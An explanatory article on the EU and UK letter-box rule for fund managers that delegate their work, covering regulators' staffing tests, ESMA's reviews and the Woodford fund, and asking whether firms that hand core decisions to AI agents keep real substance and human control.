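# Whether firms that delegate core decisions to AI agents keep real substance and control

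## The letter-box rule for fund managers and the rise of AI agents in firms

In EU and UK fund law, a letter-box entity is a fund manager that has delegated so much of its work that it no longer counts as the manager. It still holds the licence and is named in the fund's documents, but other firms choose the investments and monitor the risks. EU legislators banned this in 2011, and the UK kept the ban when it left the EU.

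Under the rule, a manager may delegate a great deal and remain a real manager as long as it keeps enough substance. Delegation means having another party perform a function for which the firm stays legally responsible. Substance means the people, expertise, resources and decision-making power that a firm itself has, as opposed to its legal form.

The legislators had in mind delegation to other companies with human portfolio managers and analysts. Financial firms now give some of the same work to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and take actions such as placing trades. A firm may hand them its core decisions, the ones that make up its main business, such as what a fund buys or whom a lender lends to. Such a firm could end up like a letter-box manager, with a licence and a board but nobody who really decides. No regulator appears to have applied the letter-box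 test to AI agents, so applying it to them is an argument by analogy, and the strength of the analogy depends on the details of the rule.

### A fund, its manager and its delegates

A fund is a pool of investors' money. It usually has no staff of its own and is run by a separate company, the manager. EU law divides funds into two types. UCITS (undertakings for collective investment in transferable securities) are the standard funds for the general public. Alternative investment funds (AIFs) are all the others, including hedge, private equity and property funds. According to the recitals of *Directive (EU) 2024/927* (2024), AIFs in the EU held €6.8 trillion in net assets at the end of 2022, about 86 per cent of it from professional investors. Managers of both types are subject to a letter-box rule, but the detailed version applies to AIF managers.

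*PERG 16.3 Managing an AIF* is a chapter of guidance from the UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), on which activities need a licence. Under this guidance, a company manages an alternative investment fund (AIF) if it performs portfolio management (choosing what the fund buys and sells) or risk management. To get the licence, it must take on both. Managers also handle many other tasks, such as valuing the assets, keeping the register of investors and marketing the fund, but an outside company that does only those tasks is not managing the fund.

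A delegate is a third company that performs some of the manager's functions on its behalf. Suppose a manager in Dublin runs a fund of Asian shares and hires a firm in Singapore to pick them. The fund has appointed the Dublin company, which has a contract with the Singapore firm. If the Singapore firm buys something that the fund's policy forbids, the Dublin company is responsible for it to the fund and its investors. The Singapore firm may in turn hire a sub-delegate, such as a specialist in Vietnamese shares.

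Managers have to justify this delegation with what the law calls objective reasons, and the criteria for these are a fair summary of why delegation is so common. Article 76 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 231/2013* (2012), which fills in the detail of the AIF rules, lists four: better business processes, lower costs, the delegate's expertise in administration or in particular markets, and the delegate's access to trading around the world. A manager could give most of these reasons for using AI agents too.

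### What a manager must keep when it delegates

The basic rule is Article 20 of the European Union's *Directive 2011/61/EU* (2011), usually called AIFMD after the alternative investment fund managers it regulates. A manager must notify its regulator before a delegation takes effect and be able to give objective reasons for the whole delegation structure, including any further delegation by its delegates.

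Several conditions concern the delegate. It needs sufficient resources, and the people who run it need experience and a good reputation. A delegate that takes on portfolio management or risk management must itself have authorisation or registration as an asset manager and be under supervision; otherwise the manager needs the regulator's approval in advance. If the delegate is outside the EU, its home supervisor and the manager's must also cooperate. Some candidates are excluded. The depositary, the institution that keeps the fund's assets safe, may not take over portfolio management or risk management, and other firms with conflicting interests may do so only if they separate the conflicting tasks and disclose the conflicts. (Whether software can be a delegate in this sense at all is a separate legal question.)

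The condition most directly relevant to control is that the manager must be able to monitor the delegated activity effectively and give the delegate further instructions at any time. The manager must also be able to withdraw the delegation with immediate effect when that is in the investors' interest.

Article 75 of the Commission's regulation places detailed duties on a manager that delegates. The manager must at all times have the expertise and resources to supervise the delegated functions. It must instruct the delegate on how to carry out the fund's investment policy and keep checking that it complies. The written contract must give the manager rights to information, inspection, and access to the delegate's books and premises. The manager must also keep the work going at the same quality after a delegation ends, either by moving the functions to another company or by performing them itself.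 This last duty is demanding when combined with the power to withdraw a delegation immediately. A manager will hesitate to use that power if it has nowhere else to take the work.

Under Article 81, a delegate may pass work on to a sub-delegate only after the manager has agreed in writing, and a general consent given in advance does not count. Under Article 79, the manager, its auditors and the regulator must have effective access to data about the delegated functions.

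The third paragraph of Article 20 sets out the letter-box ban in the same sentence as a rule on liability. Delegation does not change the manager's liability to the fund and its investors, and the manager may not delegate so much that, "in essence", it can no longer be considered the manager and becomes a letter-box entity. The legislators evidently did not think liability alone would be enough, since a manager that is fully liable for everything its delegates do can still breach the ban.

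The FCA's *FUND 3.10 Delegation*, which implements Article 20, sets the same conditions for UK managers. The UCITS directive has a shorter clause to the same effect, reproduced on the *Article 13* page of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators. Under this clause, the management company stays liable, the people who run it must remain free to instruct the delegate or end the mandate at once, and the company may not delegate so much that it becomes a letter-box entity.

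### The four situations in Article 82

The directive does not define a letter-box entity, but Article 82 of the Commission's regulation lists four situations, (a) to (d), any one of which is enough for a finding that a firm is a letter-box entity. The regulation applies in "at least" these situations, so a regulator could find a letter-box entity in other situations too.

In situation (a), the manager no longer has the expertise and resources it needs to supervise the delegated tasks effectively and manage the risks of delegating them. The words "no longer retains" fit a slow decline as well as a sudden one. A manager could become a letter-box without anyone deciding that it should, for example if it had a capable team when it got its licence and then lost its analysts one by one as the delegate took over the interesting work.

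In situation (b), the manager no longer has the power to take decisions in the key areas for which its senior management is responsible, or no longer has the power to perform senior management functions, particularly carrying out the fund's general investment policy and strategies. Senior managers do not have to pick every share, but they must be able to decide larger matters, such as whether the fund should leave a market or how to turn its stated strategy into a portfolio.

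Situation (c) is a loss of contact with the delegate. It arises when the manager loses its contractual rights to ask questions, inspect, have access or give instructions, or when it still has those rights on paper but can no longer use them in practice. For example, the manager may have a right to inspect a delegate that never opens its files.

The second branch is likely to matter more for AI agents. A firm normally has every formal right over software it runs, but it may still be unable to find out why an agent made a particular trade or to give the agent an instruction that it reliably follows.

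Situation (d) compares quantities. The manager delegates investment management functions to an extent that exceeds "by a substantial margin" what it performs itself. The regulation contains no number for the margin. A manager that runs 40 per cent of a fund's assets and delegates 60 per cent has delegated half as much again as it has kept, and nothing in the text settles whether that is substantial. The regulator has to look at the whole delegation structure and weigh the share of assets under delegation together with seven qualitative criteria:

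- the types of assets in the fund, and how much the delegated ones matter for its risk and return
- how much the delegated assets matter for reaching the fund's investment goals
- the spread of the investments across countries and sectors
- the fund's risk profile
- the type of investment strategy
- the types of tasks delegated, compared with the types retained
- the arrangement of delegates and sub-delegates, including where they operate, their corporate structure and whether they belong to the manager's own group

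The share of assets a manager keeps is not enough to show how much of the investment management it does. In a hypothetical fund, the manager looks after government bonds worth 80 per cent of the assets and holds most of them to maturity. A delegate trades derivatives with the other 20 per cent, which produce nearly all of the fund's gains and losses. The delegate therefore does most of the investment management under the first two criteria, even though the manager looks after most of the assets. Counting tasks can mislead in the same way, because a manager that keeps the record-keeping and compliance reports while the delegate makes the investment choices has retained many tasks but little investment management.

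Situations (a) to (c), unlike (d), set minimum requirements that a manager must meet however much it delegates. A manager that runs half the portfolio in-house is still a letter-box entity if nobody on its staff can supervise the other half. For a firm with AI agents, these requirements are easier to apply than the comparison in (d). One can ask of any firm whether its staff have the expertise to supervise an agent and the power to overrule it. Comparing how much investment management the agent and the staff each do is harder once an agent produces in an hour the research that used to take a team a month. Measured by output, the agent would nearly always do more, so the comparison would have to rely mostly on the qualitative criteria about the types of tasks and their importance for risk and return.

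### Who is the manager once the manager is a letter-box?

Under Article 82, a letter-box entity also no longer counts as the fund's manager. Because managing an AIF is the activity that needs a licence, a literal reading has the odd result that a company that delegates too much escapes the regulation it has just broken.

The FCA rejects that reading in its question-and-answer guidance (questions 3.8 to 3.13, as of April 2024). In its view, a manager that has become a letter-box entity is still carrying on the regulated activity. One reason is that Article 82 concerns who is acting as the manager, whereas the UK statutory order that defines regulated activities refers only to managing a fund, and the two definitions differ in other ways. The other reason is that regulation is partly meant to stop managers from delegating to this degree, and the FCA could not stop them if such delegation put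 them outside its reach.

A delegate does not normally count as managing the fund, even if it picks every investment, because it acts for a manager who does. But if the delegation has made the manager a letter-box entity, the FCA may treat the delegate as managing the fund, because it is in practice doing what a manager does and the regulator needs to know who the real manager is. The delegate would then need its own manager's licence, and without one it may be breaking the UK's general prohibition on unlicensed financial business.

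If the letter-box manager has given all the delegated functions to one company, that company is probably managing the fund. If it has divided them among several companies, perhaps none of them is managing the fund, in which case the original manager remains the only firm carrying on the regulated activity, although it does hardly any of the managing.

A firm with AI agents could be in a similar position. The closest equivalent to an outside delegate is often the model provider, the company that makes and runs the AI model the agents depend on. A provider that sells the same model to thousands of customers has not agreed to run anyone's fund, and it would be hard to call it the real manager. If that is right, the second half of the FCA's answer applies to nobody, and everything depends on the licensed firm.

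The guidance also covers cases where Article 82 does not strictly apply, such as a UK delegate working for an overseas manager. In these cases the FCA considers the Article 82 factors but is not bound by them. It looks at the importance of the tasks the manager carries out, the manager's right and ability to oversee and control, and "the degree to which these rights are exercised". The last factor goes a little further than the wording of Article 82, where the test is whether the manager has powers and can use them. Under the FCA's broader approach, a power the manager never uses counts for less.

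### What the 2024 revision added

The directive already mentioned, which lawyers call AIFMD II, revised both EU fund directives in 2024. *Delegation under AIFMD II* (2025), by the law firm Arthur Cox, concludes that it widens the scope of the rules and adds to what managers must report, but does not fundamentally change how delegation works. Member states had to bring it into national law by 16 April 2026. The amended reporting duties apply from 16 April 2027, according to *AIFMD 2 / UCITS 6*, by the law firm Arendt.

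The revision requires at least two natural persons to decide how the manager conducts its business. They must work for it full-time, as employees or as members of its governing body, and must live in the EU. The legislators added in a recital that a large or complex manager may need more than two. "Natural persons" means human beings, so software cannot fill either position, however much of the work it does.

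A company that applies for a licence must now describe the roles, seniority and reporting lines of the people who run it, how much time each gives to each responsibility, and the human and technical resources that support them. It must describe the resources for in-house portfolio or risk management separately from those for monitoring delegates. For each fund, it must state whether it delegates these functions partly or in full. A manager can therefore declare that it fully delegates portfolio management without automatically being in breach.

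Once licensed, managers must regularly report to the regulator:

- the number of staff, in full-time equivalents, who do day-to-day portfolio or risk management
- the number of staff, counted in the same way, who monitor the delegates
- the amount and percentage of each fund's assets under delegated portfolio management
- the number and dates of their reviews of delegates, with the problems they found and what they did about them

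The European Union stated in recital 11 that data on the amount and percentage of delegated assets give an overview, but "are not on their own an evidential indicator" of whether a manager has adequate substance or effective oversight. A manager that delegates 95 per cent of its assets but has a strong supervising team may oversee them better than one that delegates 30 per cent and has nobody who understands that portion. Article 82 likewise treats the share of assets as one consideration within one of four situations.

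The new reports would be poorly suited to firms that use AI agents. A licence application covers technical resources as well as human ones, but the regular reports count only people. A manager that replaced eight of its ten analysts with agents and delegated nothing to outside companies would report a drop in staff and a delegated percentage that stayed at zero.

AIFMD II also brings the UCITS rules closer to those for AIFs. UCITS management companies must now give objective reasons for delegating, and the Commission can now supplement the short UCITS clause with a detailed test for when such a company becomes a letter-box entity. ESMA must report by 16 April 2029 on how managers delegate in practice and whether they comply with the rules on delegation and substance.

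### What makes an AI system an agent

Banks and insurers used AI long before there were AI agents. A credit-scoring model takes in facts about an applicant and returns a number, and a fraud model flags suspicious payments. Each model does one defined task, then a person or a fixed procedure takes the next step.

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) describes an agent as a system that takes a goal someone has given it, breaks it into smaller tasks, selects tools such as databases or other software, checks the intermediate results and revises its approach. An agent told to keep a bond fund within its risk limits might read the day's prices, calculate the fund's exposure, look for bonds to sell, compare quotes from several dealers and send the orders. No one writes out these steps beforehand, and they might be different on another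 day.

Sheldon Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the FCA's board, points out that vendors now apply the label "agentic" to older rule-based workflows with little real autonomy. For Mills, a system is an agent if it decides how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to ask a person. How much this autonomy matters to a regulator depends on what the firm allows the system to do, how much the system decides without a person, and where human approval is required. These are part of what can be called the agent's mandate, meaning the goals, limits and permissions within which it may act. A human delegate's mandate consists of the investment policy and the instructions that come with the contract.

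The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete without help is also growing quickly. Mills cites the research group METR, which measures task length by the time a skilled human would need. The length of task that agents complete about half of the time grew from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every seven months and faster towards the end. These are software tasks, so the figures do not translate directly into fund management or lending, but they suggest that agents can come to do long stretches of work between human checks.

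### The autonomy spectrum

Mills sorts uses of AI into five levels by what is left for the person to do, drawing on Feng and colleagues' *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). Each level is named after the person's role. The name of the third level, "consultant", can be confusing because it refers to the person, whom the AI consults for guidance while it does most of the work. The examples are from retail finance.

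| Level | Human role | What the AI does | Example from Mills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on demand | Summarises the terms of a product |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | Compares savings products while the user refines the search |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for guidance | Builds a plan for switching products and asks for preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Prepares or starts actions; the person signs off key steps | Prepares an application or a transfer for approval |
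| 5 | Observer | Acts continuously within limits set in advance; the person monitors | Executes approved actions and logs them for review |

The risks change as the human's role moves from operator to observer. For an operator, the risk is that the AI's answer is inaccurate. Collaborators and consultants may rely too much on its recommendations or challenge them too weakly. For an approver, much depends on how well someone set the permissions and safeguards beforehand. An observer no longer makes the individual decisions, and Mills sees the deepest problems of consent, accountability, audit and redress in this role.

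A fund manager that has delegated its portfolio management sets the investment policy, instructs the delegate, monitors the results and steps in when something goes wrong. At the fifth level, the observer of an AI agent has a similar role: setting the agent's limits, watching the outcomes and stepping in when the agent exceeds those limits. The law permits the fund manager to work this way if it has kept the expertise, powers and usable rights that Article 82 requires. Operating at the fifth level therefore does not by itself make a firm a letter-box, and neither does delegating a high percentage of assets.

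The fourth level is harder to classify because an approver takes part in every important step and so appears to have more control than an observer, but may not be able to judge what the agent has prepared. In that case, the firm may already have lost the expertise described in situation (a), even though a person approves every decision.

Mills thinks few parts of financial services will become entirely autonomous as firms adopt AI.

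### How far firms have moved

The Cambridge survey, the widest recent one, covered 352 financial firms (203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions), 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators between October 2025 and January 2026. Of the firms, 81 per cent were adopting AI of some kind and 52 per cent were adopting agentic AI, with 29 per cent running pilots and 23 per cent at a more mature stage. Mills notes that agentic AI was effectively absent from related surveys two years earlier.

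Some 57 per cent of fintechs had at least piloted agentic AI, against 45 per cent of traditional institutions, but the two groups were almost level past the pilot stage, at 25 and 23 per cent. Larger firms were further along than small ones. Among regulators, 28 per cent had at least a pilot.

Most of this AI does not yet make core decisions. The most common uses were process automation (79 per cent of firms), software development (75 per cent) and data visualisation (75 per cent). For more central decisions, 54 per cent of firms used or were testing AI in credit risk and underwriting, and about 40 per cent in trading and portfolio work, where traditional institutions were slightly ahead of fintechs. These numbers cover AI of every kind, so a conventional scoring model counts as much as an agent that approves loans. Outside software development and fraud detection, pilots were also more common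 than full deployment. The survey therefore did not directly measure how many firms have handed core decisions to agents, but the share is probably well below the 23 per cent that regularly use agents for any purpose.

The vendors' answers suggest what firms could do if they chose. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked them for the highest level of autonomy that their products allow:

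- 21 per cent sold systems that recommend while a person decides
- 29 per cent sold systems that act once a person has approved
- 26 per cent sold systems that act while a person can intervene
- 24 per cent sold fully autonomous systems

The first three groups correspond roughly to the consultant, the approver and the observer on Mills's scale, while the fourth may have no observer. Sixty per cent of vendors that specialise in finance offered one of the two most autonomous kinds, compared with 44 per cent of general-purpose vendors. The Cambridge researchers suggest that specialists can build regulatory rules and risk thresholds into their products, and mention well-defined, repeatable tasks such as monitoring transactions and sorting alerts. These tasks are quite different from choosing a portfolio. The question was also about what a product permits, and a client may well have a person approve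 every step.

These figures all need caution. Participation was voluntary, firms rated their own progress, and those keen on AI were probably more likely to reply. More than a third of the firms had fewer than 50 employees, and well over half were in emerging or developing economies, so the sample is a poor guide to large European fund managers. The answers are also about a year old, and the field changes quickly. A survey by the chip maker NVIDIA, which the Cambridge researchers cite, found a similar share of financial institutions, 21 per cent, with agents in production.

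Mills finds a similar picture in the UK, based on 140 written submissions and meetings with firms, technology companies, academics and consumer groups. Retail firms have mostly kept people in the loop, and most agents have a limited scope. Pilots with more autonomy are under way, and by 2030 many firms could be using AI in almost every function, including underwriting and claims, while their staff move from operating towards approving and observing. Mills regards this as a large organisational change that needs new skills and "a clearer account of what human oversight actually involves".

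## How well the letter-box rule has worked on human delegates

Article 82 sets no staffing number or fixed percentage, so a supervisor reviewing a licence application has to judge, mostly from documents, whether the applicant will really manage its funds. These judgments became urgent after the UK voted to leave the EU in 2016. British managers needed EU licences to keep running EU funds, and many planned to open an office in Dublin or Luxembourg while leaving most of the investment work in the UK.

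### From a principle to three full-time staff

ESMA was concerned that these firms would choose the country with the easiest test. Its *Opinion to support supervisory convergence in the area of investment management* (2017) gave national regulators a common standard. Regulators should look harder at any relocating firm with fewer than three full-time equivalent local staff who manage portfolios, manage risk or monitor delegates. This applies even to small firms with simple strategies, and larger firms need more such staff.

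In its opinion, ESMA also applies the test to each fund separately, so a manager cannot delegate all of one fund's portfolio and risk management and justify this by the work it does for another. The manager's staff must know enough about each delegated function to challenge the delegate, and ESMA doubts that one person could monitor a wide range of complex functions. Managers should visit their delegates regularly, including those outside the EU, and have the expertise, technology and data to replace them at short notice.

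Under ESMA's opinion, a fund manager that hires an investment adviser and formally takes every decision itself is still delegating investment management if it follows the advice without a qualified analysis of its own. Checking only that a proposed trade stays within the fund's limits is not enough. By this standard, a firm whose staff approve an AI agent's trades after only a limit check has delegated the decision. It is less clear whether the standard would apply to software, because under the same opinion buying standard software "off-the-shelf" falls outside the delegation rules.

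The Luxembourg tax firm ATOZ argued in *ESMA's opinions to support European supervisory convergence in the Brexit context* (2017) that several of ESMA's expectations on substance and delegation went beyond what the law required.

Luxembourg's regulator, the CSSF, nevertheless wrote a similar minimum into its Circular 18/698. According to the law firm Dechert's *Luxembourg CSSF reshapes organisational rules*, a manager must have at least three full-time equivalents resident in Luxembourg, and the CSSF grants no exceptions. At least two "conducting officers" run the firm. They may hold the same post at a second manager only if each manager has less than €1.5 billion in assets. The circular also limits working time to 1,920 hours a year (40 hours a week for 48 weeks), according to Lexgo's *New CSSF circular on AIFMs UCITS ManCos*. This lets a regulator add up the hours someone has promised to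 different firms and check whether the total is possible.

The Central Bank of Ireland issued its own guidance, usually called CP86, in December 2016. It applied to new applicants from 2017 and existing managers from July 2018. Each manager must appoint locally based "designated persons" to carry out its managerial functions and oversee the delegates.

### What Ireland found when it checked

The Irish regulator, the Central Bank of Ireland, then examined how firms had applied the guidance. Its *Thematic review of fund management companies' governance, management and effectiveness* (2020) covered all 358 active managers over 18 months. Staff sent out an 88-question questionnaire, read about 1,480 documents and held 30 on-site meetings.

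Some firms largely complied, but a significant number of older ones had changed little. Many designated persons gave too little time to the role or had too little support. They did not examine delegates' monthly reports closely enough or analyse them independently. Some of these reports were too poor to allow a meaningful review, and the managers had done nothing about it. In a significant number of cases, problems with a delegated investment manager stayed unresolved for too long.

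Boards had similar weaknesses. Some approved a new fund's strategy just before launch, often with no sign that they had discussed it earlier. Each firm has a director responsible for checking that its resources are adequate. Many of these directors were satisfied with staffing but could not show how they had reached that conclusion.

All these firms had filled the required posts, but many lacked evidence that the people in them had questioned anything. In response, the Central Bank told every manager to have the equivalent of at least three full-time staff who were suitably qualified and senior, and more at all but the smallest and simplest firms. It also told boards to assess their staff's skills and available time, and how they would keep challenging each delegate independently.

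The Central Bank was much happier with firms it had licensed since 2017, including those that had moved from the UK. It concluded that applying the guidance had given them appropriate and effective resources. ESMA later reviewed some of these licensing decisions and disagreed.

### ESMA's request for firmer limits

In August 2020 ESMA's chair, Steven Maijoor, asked the European Commission to change the law. His letter, *Review of the Alternative Investment Fund Managers Directive* (Maijoor, 2020), describes managers that delegate most or even all portfolio management and keep only some control functions, such as risk management. Other companies may then provide most of the staff and computer systems behind a fund and receive much of the management fee. Maijoor questioned whether the licensed firm could still manage such a fund effectively, and suggested either clear quantitative limits on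 delegation or a list of core functions that a manager must always perform itself.

The letter raises two further problems that a headcount may not show. Some managers filled posts with secondees on loan from a consultancy or a sister company, who sometimes kept working from their usual offices in another country. Others relied on their group for "supporting tasks", such as investment research or risk calculations, and national regulators disagreed about whether these counted as delegation.

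ESMA was also worried about white-label managers, which set up a fund for a business partner and then usually appoint that partner to run or advise on the investments. The partner is both the manager's delegate and its client. If the manager challenges the partner too hard, the partner can take the fund and its fees to another manager. Maijoor cited the Woodford fund as an example of a fund that carried its partner's name.

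ICMA (2020), an association of capital market firms, saw no need for new limits, replying that existing regulation and supervision were already dealing with loopholes and lack of substance. Commission staff had similarly called the delegation rules proportionate that June, according to Freshfields' *ESMA identifies issues for AIFMD review*. The 2024 revision required more reporting and two full-time decision-makers, but did not include the quantitative limits ESMA had sought.

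### The peer review of national regulators

ESMA's *Peer review into the NCAs' handling of relocation to the EU* (2022) tested the industry's claim that supervision was dealing with the problem. For fund managers, the reviewers looked at the four countries that had licensed the most relocating firms between June 2017 and December 2020. None of the four regulators met expectations on delegation, because none had thoroughly reviewed firms' reasons for delegating and their checks on delegates. On staff and technical resources the results differed:

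| Country | Minimum for the smallest managers | ESMA's assessment of how the regulator checked resources |
|---|---|---|
| France | Three employees or full-time equivalents | Fully met expectations |
| Luxembourg | Three full-time equivalents | Partially met expectations |
| Ireland | Three people, not necessarily full-time | Did not meet expectations |
| Netherlands | Three people, not necessarily full-time | Did not meet expectations |

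The individual cases explain the low marks. Ireland licensed a manager that expected €80–90 billion in assets in its first year. An organisation chart would have shown ten people, but the manager had only two employees, one of them a personal assistant and office manager. Five part-time secondees from a white-label firm held the senior posts. Each had seven to nine other mandates, worked outside the manager's offices and lacked full access to its systems. The other three were support staff who worked for a group company in the UK.

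In a Dutch case involving more than €33 billion, the manager had effectively delegated all portfolio management and much of the daily risk management to a UK company in its group. The Dutch regulator granted the licence even though the entry for letter-box entities on its own checklist read "insufficient". The regulator attributed the entry to internal organisational issues and told the reviewers that it had completed the checks.

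In Luxembourg, one manager's board consisted of representatives of its UK parent, which was also the delegate, and one independent local member, who sat on more than 41 other boards. A working year of 1,920 hours, divided equally, would leave about 46 hours for each board.

The reviewers also found that managers in the Irish cases passed up to 90 per cent of their management fees to the UK group for portfolio management. ESMA took this as a sign of weak substance that deserved further investigation. The sign is useful because fees are harder to rearrange for an inspection than job titles, but it is far from conclusive. Choosing investments usually costs more than supervising a delegate who chooses them, so even a conscientious manager may pass on most of its fee.

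ESMA picked the sample cases as illustrations, so they do not show how common such firms were. Ireland's regulator disputed some of the findings on fund managers, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank rejects negative European watchdog findings on Brexit-related approvals* (2022), and Luxembourg's disagreed with the conclusions, according to Investment Officer's *Luxembourg fund managers ordered to review costs and fees*. The Irish regulator told the reviewers that it had made the €80–90 billion manager hire more people when the firm applied to extend its licence six months later, and that it had allowed no other relocating firm such an arrangement. That is a fair defence of its later practice, but the manager had already been operating with very few staff.

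### The Woodford Equity Income Fund

Neil Woodford was one of Britain's best-known fund managers, and the Woodford Equity Income Fund was marketed largely on his reputation. Link Fund Solutions was legally responsible for the fund as its authorised corporate director, the UK term for the firm that manages a fund set up as a company. Link delegated the choice of investments to Woodford Investment Management.

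The fund let investors withdraw their money at short notice, so it needed enough assets that it could sell quickly. Shares in large listed companies sell in minutes, while a stake in a private company may take months to sell. The danger grows as investors leave. Suppose a fund has £40 million in easily sold shares and £60 million in private companies, and investors withdraw £30 million. If the fund pays them by selling only the easily sold shares, it has £10 million of those left, and they fall from 40 per cent of the fund to 14 per cent. Investors who leave early are paid in full at the expense of those who stay, because the fund may have nothing left that it can sell quickly when the next investors want to withdraw.

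Woodford's fund declined in this way. It shrank from more than £10 billion in June 2017 to £3.5 billion (£3.7 billion in another account), while Woodford increased its exposure to unlisted British companies, according to Investment News NZ's *Not frozen in time*. Link suspended withdrawals on 3 June 2019, trapping up to 300,000 investors. The fund could sell only 8 per cent of its investments within seven days, when investors should have been able to get their money within four, according to FCA findings reproduced in Comsure's *The FCA issued £45.9 million in fines to Neil Woodford*.

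The FCA's documents show that Link was already worried about the fund's liquidity in 2017 but did too little about it, Investment News NZ reported. The FCA dates Link's failure to manage liquidity properly from 31 July 2018 to the day of the suspension. Link also failed to oversee Woodford's firm properly or to make sure that someone acted on the concerns, according to *FCA issues warning notice to Woodford and LFS* (Pratt, 2024).

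The rules for retail funds required Link to keep the power to instruct or dismiss its delegate, so it could have told Woodford to stop buying unlisted shares, or dismissed him. ESMA's account of white-label managers suggests that a firm in Link's position might hesitate to do either for fear of losing the business, but it does not establish that this fear held Link back.

In the FCA's view, Woodford had a "defective and unreasonably narrow" understanding of his responsibilities, according to interactive investor's *FCA fines and bans Neil Woodford*. The FCA says he did not accept that he had to oversee the management of the fund's liquidity, and that he failed to oversee his firm's relationship with Link properly, even after Link had raised concerns. Baxter-Derrington's (2024) *Woodford argues responsibility for liquidity failings lies with Link Fund Solutions* reports that Woodford and his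 firm call the FCA's case "unprecedented and fundamentally misconceived" and blame Link for the liquidity failings. If the FCA is right about both firms, Link, the manager, watched the risk without stopping it, while Woodford's firm, the delegate creating the risk, regarded it as Link's concern.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) required Link to pay restitution of £298,403,919, or a lower sum under a court-approved scheme. The FCA based this on breaches of Principles 2 and 6, two of its general principles for firms, rather than on the letter-box ban. The scheme the High Court approved in February 2024 pays up to £230 million, or about 77 per cent of the losses the FCA attributed to Link's conduct. According to the FCA, investors had separately received £2.56 billion from the sale of the fund's assets, and the scheme does not compensate them for investments that simply performed badly. The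 law firm CMS notes that without the agreement, the FCA would also have proposed a £50 million penalty.

The FCA's *Decision Notice* (2025), dated 1 July, sets out the regulator's decision to fine Woodford £5,888,800 and ban him from holding senior manager roles or managing funds for retail investors. A parallel notice sets out a £40 million fine for his firm. Both have taken the matter to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court, so the FCA describes its findings as provisional. The Tribunal does not appear to have ruled yet. It can decide what penalty is appropriate, but on the ban it can only dismiss the challenge or send the decision back to the FCA.

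In June 2026 the FCA opened a second case, bringing civil proceedings against Woodford and W4.0, an investment strategy platform he co-founded, for allegedly giving investment advice and promoting investments without a licence. It is seeking an injunction, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Sharing views or providing regulated investment advice?* (2026). Grice's *We do not accept the FCA's characterisation* (2026) reports that W4.0 rejects the FCA's description of its business. This dispute does not affect who was responsible for the old fund's liquidity.

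### What a headcount can measure

Supervisors have good reasons to count staff. The number is easy to check, hard to dispute and comparable across firms. A manager with almost nobody on its payroll cannot challenge a large delegate, whatever procedures it has on paper. A minimum of three real full-time staff would have immediately exposed the Irish manager that had only two employees.

But the usefulness of the count depends on how it is defined. The Irish and Dutch regulators initially accepted three people, but three people with several other jobs may do less work than one full-time employee. Even full-time staff may lack the knowledge to question a delegate, or the standing to insist on an answer. The Irish review found the more ordinary problem of staff who received the reports but did not examine them closely.

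For this reason the Central Bank of Ireland also looks for records of challenge, such as a question to the delegate, an independent analysis or a report to the board. These are better evidence than a staff list, but the Woodford case suggests they are not enough either. Link noticed the risk and raised it with the delegate, so its files would presumably have contained evidence of challenge. An inspector would also have had to ask what changed afterwards, and what Link did when too little changed. The FCA's later guidance fits this lesson because it covers how far a manager exercises its rights as well as whether it has them.

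The number of people a firm assigns to oversee its AI agents would be an equally weak measure. A more informative measure would be a record of when those people disagreed with an agent, what they did about it, and whether the agent's behaviour changed.

### Did the rule deter empty managers?

Defenders of the rule can reply that scandals and inspection reports show only its failures and leave out firms that hired properly or never applied because they could not meet the standard. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Follow up on thematic review of fund management companies' governance* (2022) provides the best evidence that firms did hire. Between 2019 and 2022, the average firm's full-time-equivalent staff in designated-person and support roles rose from 3.2 to 10. Directors' time commitment almost doubled, and 67 per cent of firms now had a dedicated chief executive, which the vast majority had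 lacked at the first review.

The average rose partly because some firms left. The first review covered 358 managers, and only 148 completed the later survey. The number of self-managed investment companies, funds that act as their own manager, fell by 90 per cent. If both averages cover all the firms in their surveys, total staff in these roles grew by nearly 30 per cent, from roughly 1,150 to 1,480, rather than tripling. Still, the ten largest managers roughly tripled the resources in their managerial functions, which is hard to explain by the disappearance of small firms.

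The departures may be a sign of deterrence. The Central Bank thinks the cost of the higher staffing requirement may have played a part, and a firm that closes because it cannot afford three qualified people is the kind of firm the rule was meant to discourage. But Brexit and industry growth were changing the sector at the same time, and the survey has no comparison group. The Central Bank also cautions that it surveyed resources and did not review whether firms had fully implemented the guidance. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the rule left managers better resourced, but little evidence that they supervise their delegates better.

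Most of the self-managed companies moved their business to third-party managers, which run funds for outside clients. By 2022 these managers looked after about €540 billion in Ireland. They can afford larger teams and more specialists than a small fund could. When a client also chooses the investments, the manager faces the same conflict of interest that ESMA illustrated with Woodford.

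## The view that legal responsibility is enough

Supervisors have found it hard to judge a fund manager's substance even when the delegates are human. For AI agents, many UK firms favour a simpler approach. They argue that an agent is a tool and that the firm using it is responsible for what it does. If the agent buys unsuitable bonds or unfairly turns down a borrower, the firm has legally done so. On this view, regulators can hold the firm and its managers to account for the results, and do not need a separate test of whether the firm has enough people and expertise of its own.

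The FCA's position is close to this view. It relies on existing rules to govern AI and leaves responsibility with the firm, but it also expects firms to understand the systems they use.

### The case for relying on responsibility

An AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. Mills notes that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has confirmed this. Responsibility therefore has to rest with a person or a company, and firms that have tried to shift it onto software have had little success. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) arose after a chatbot on the airline's website gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

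A fund manager probably could not escape responsibility for a bad trade by blaming its AI agent. In *AI in asset management*, the accountancy firm Buzzacott warns that the FCA will not accept "the black box made the decision" as a defence.

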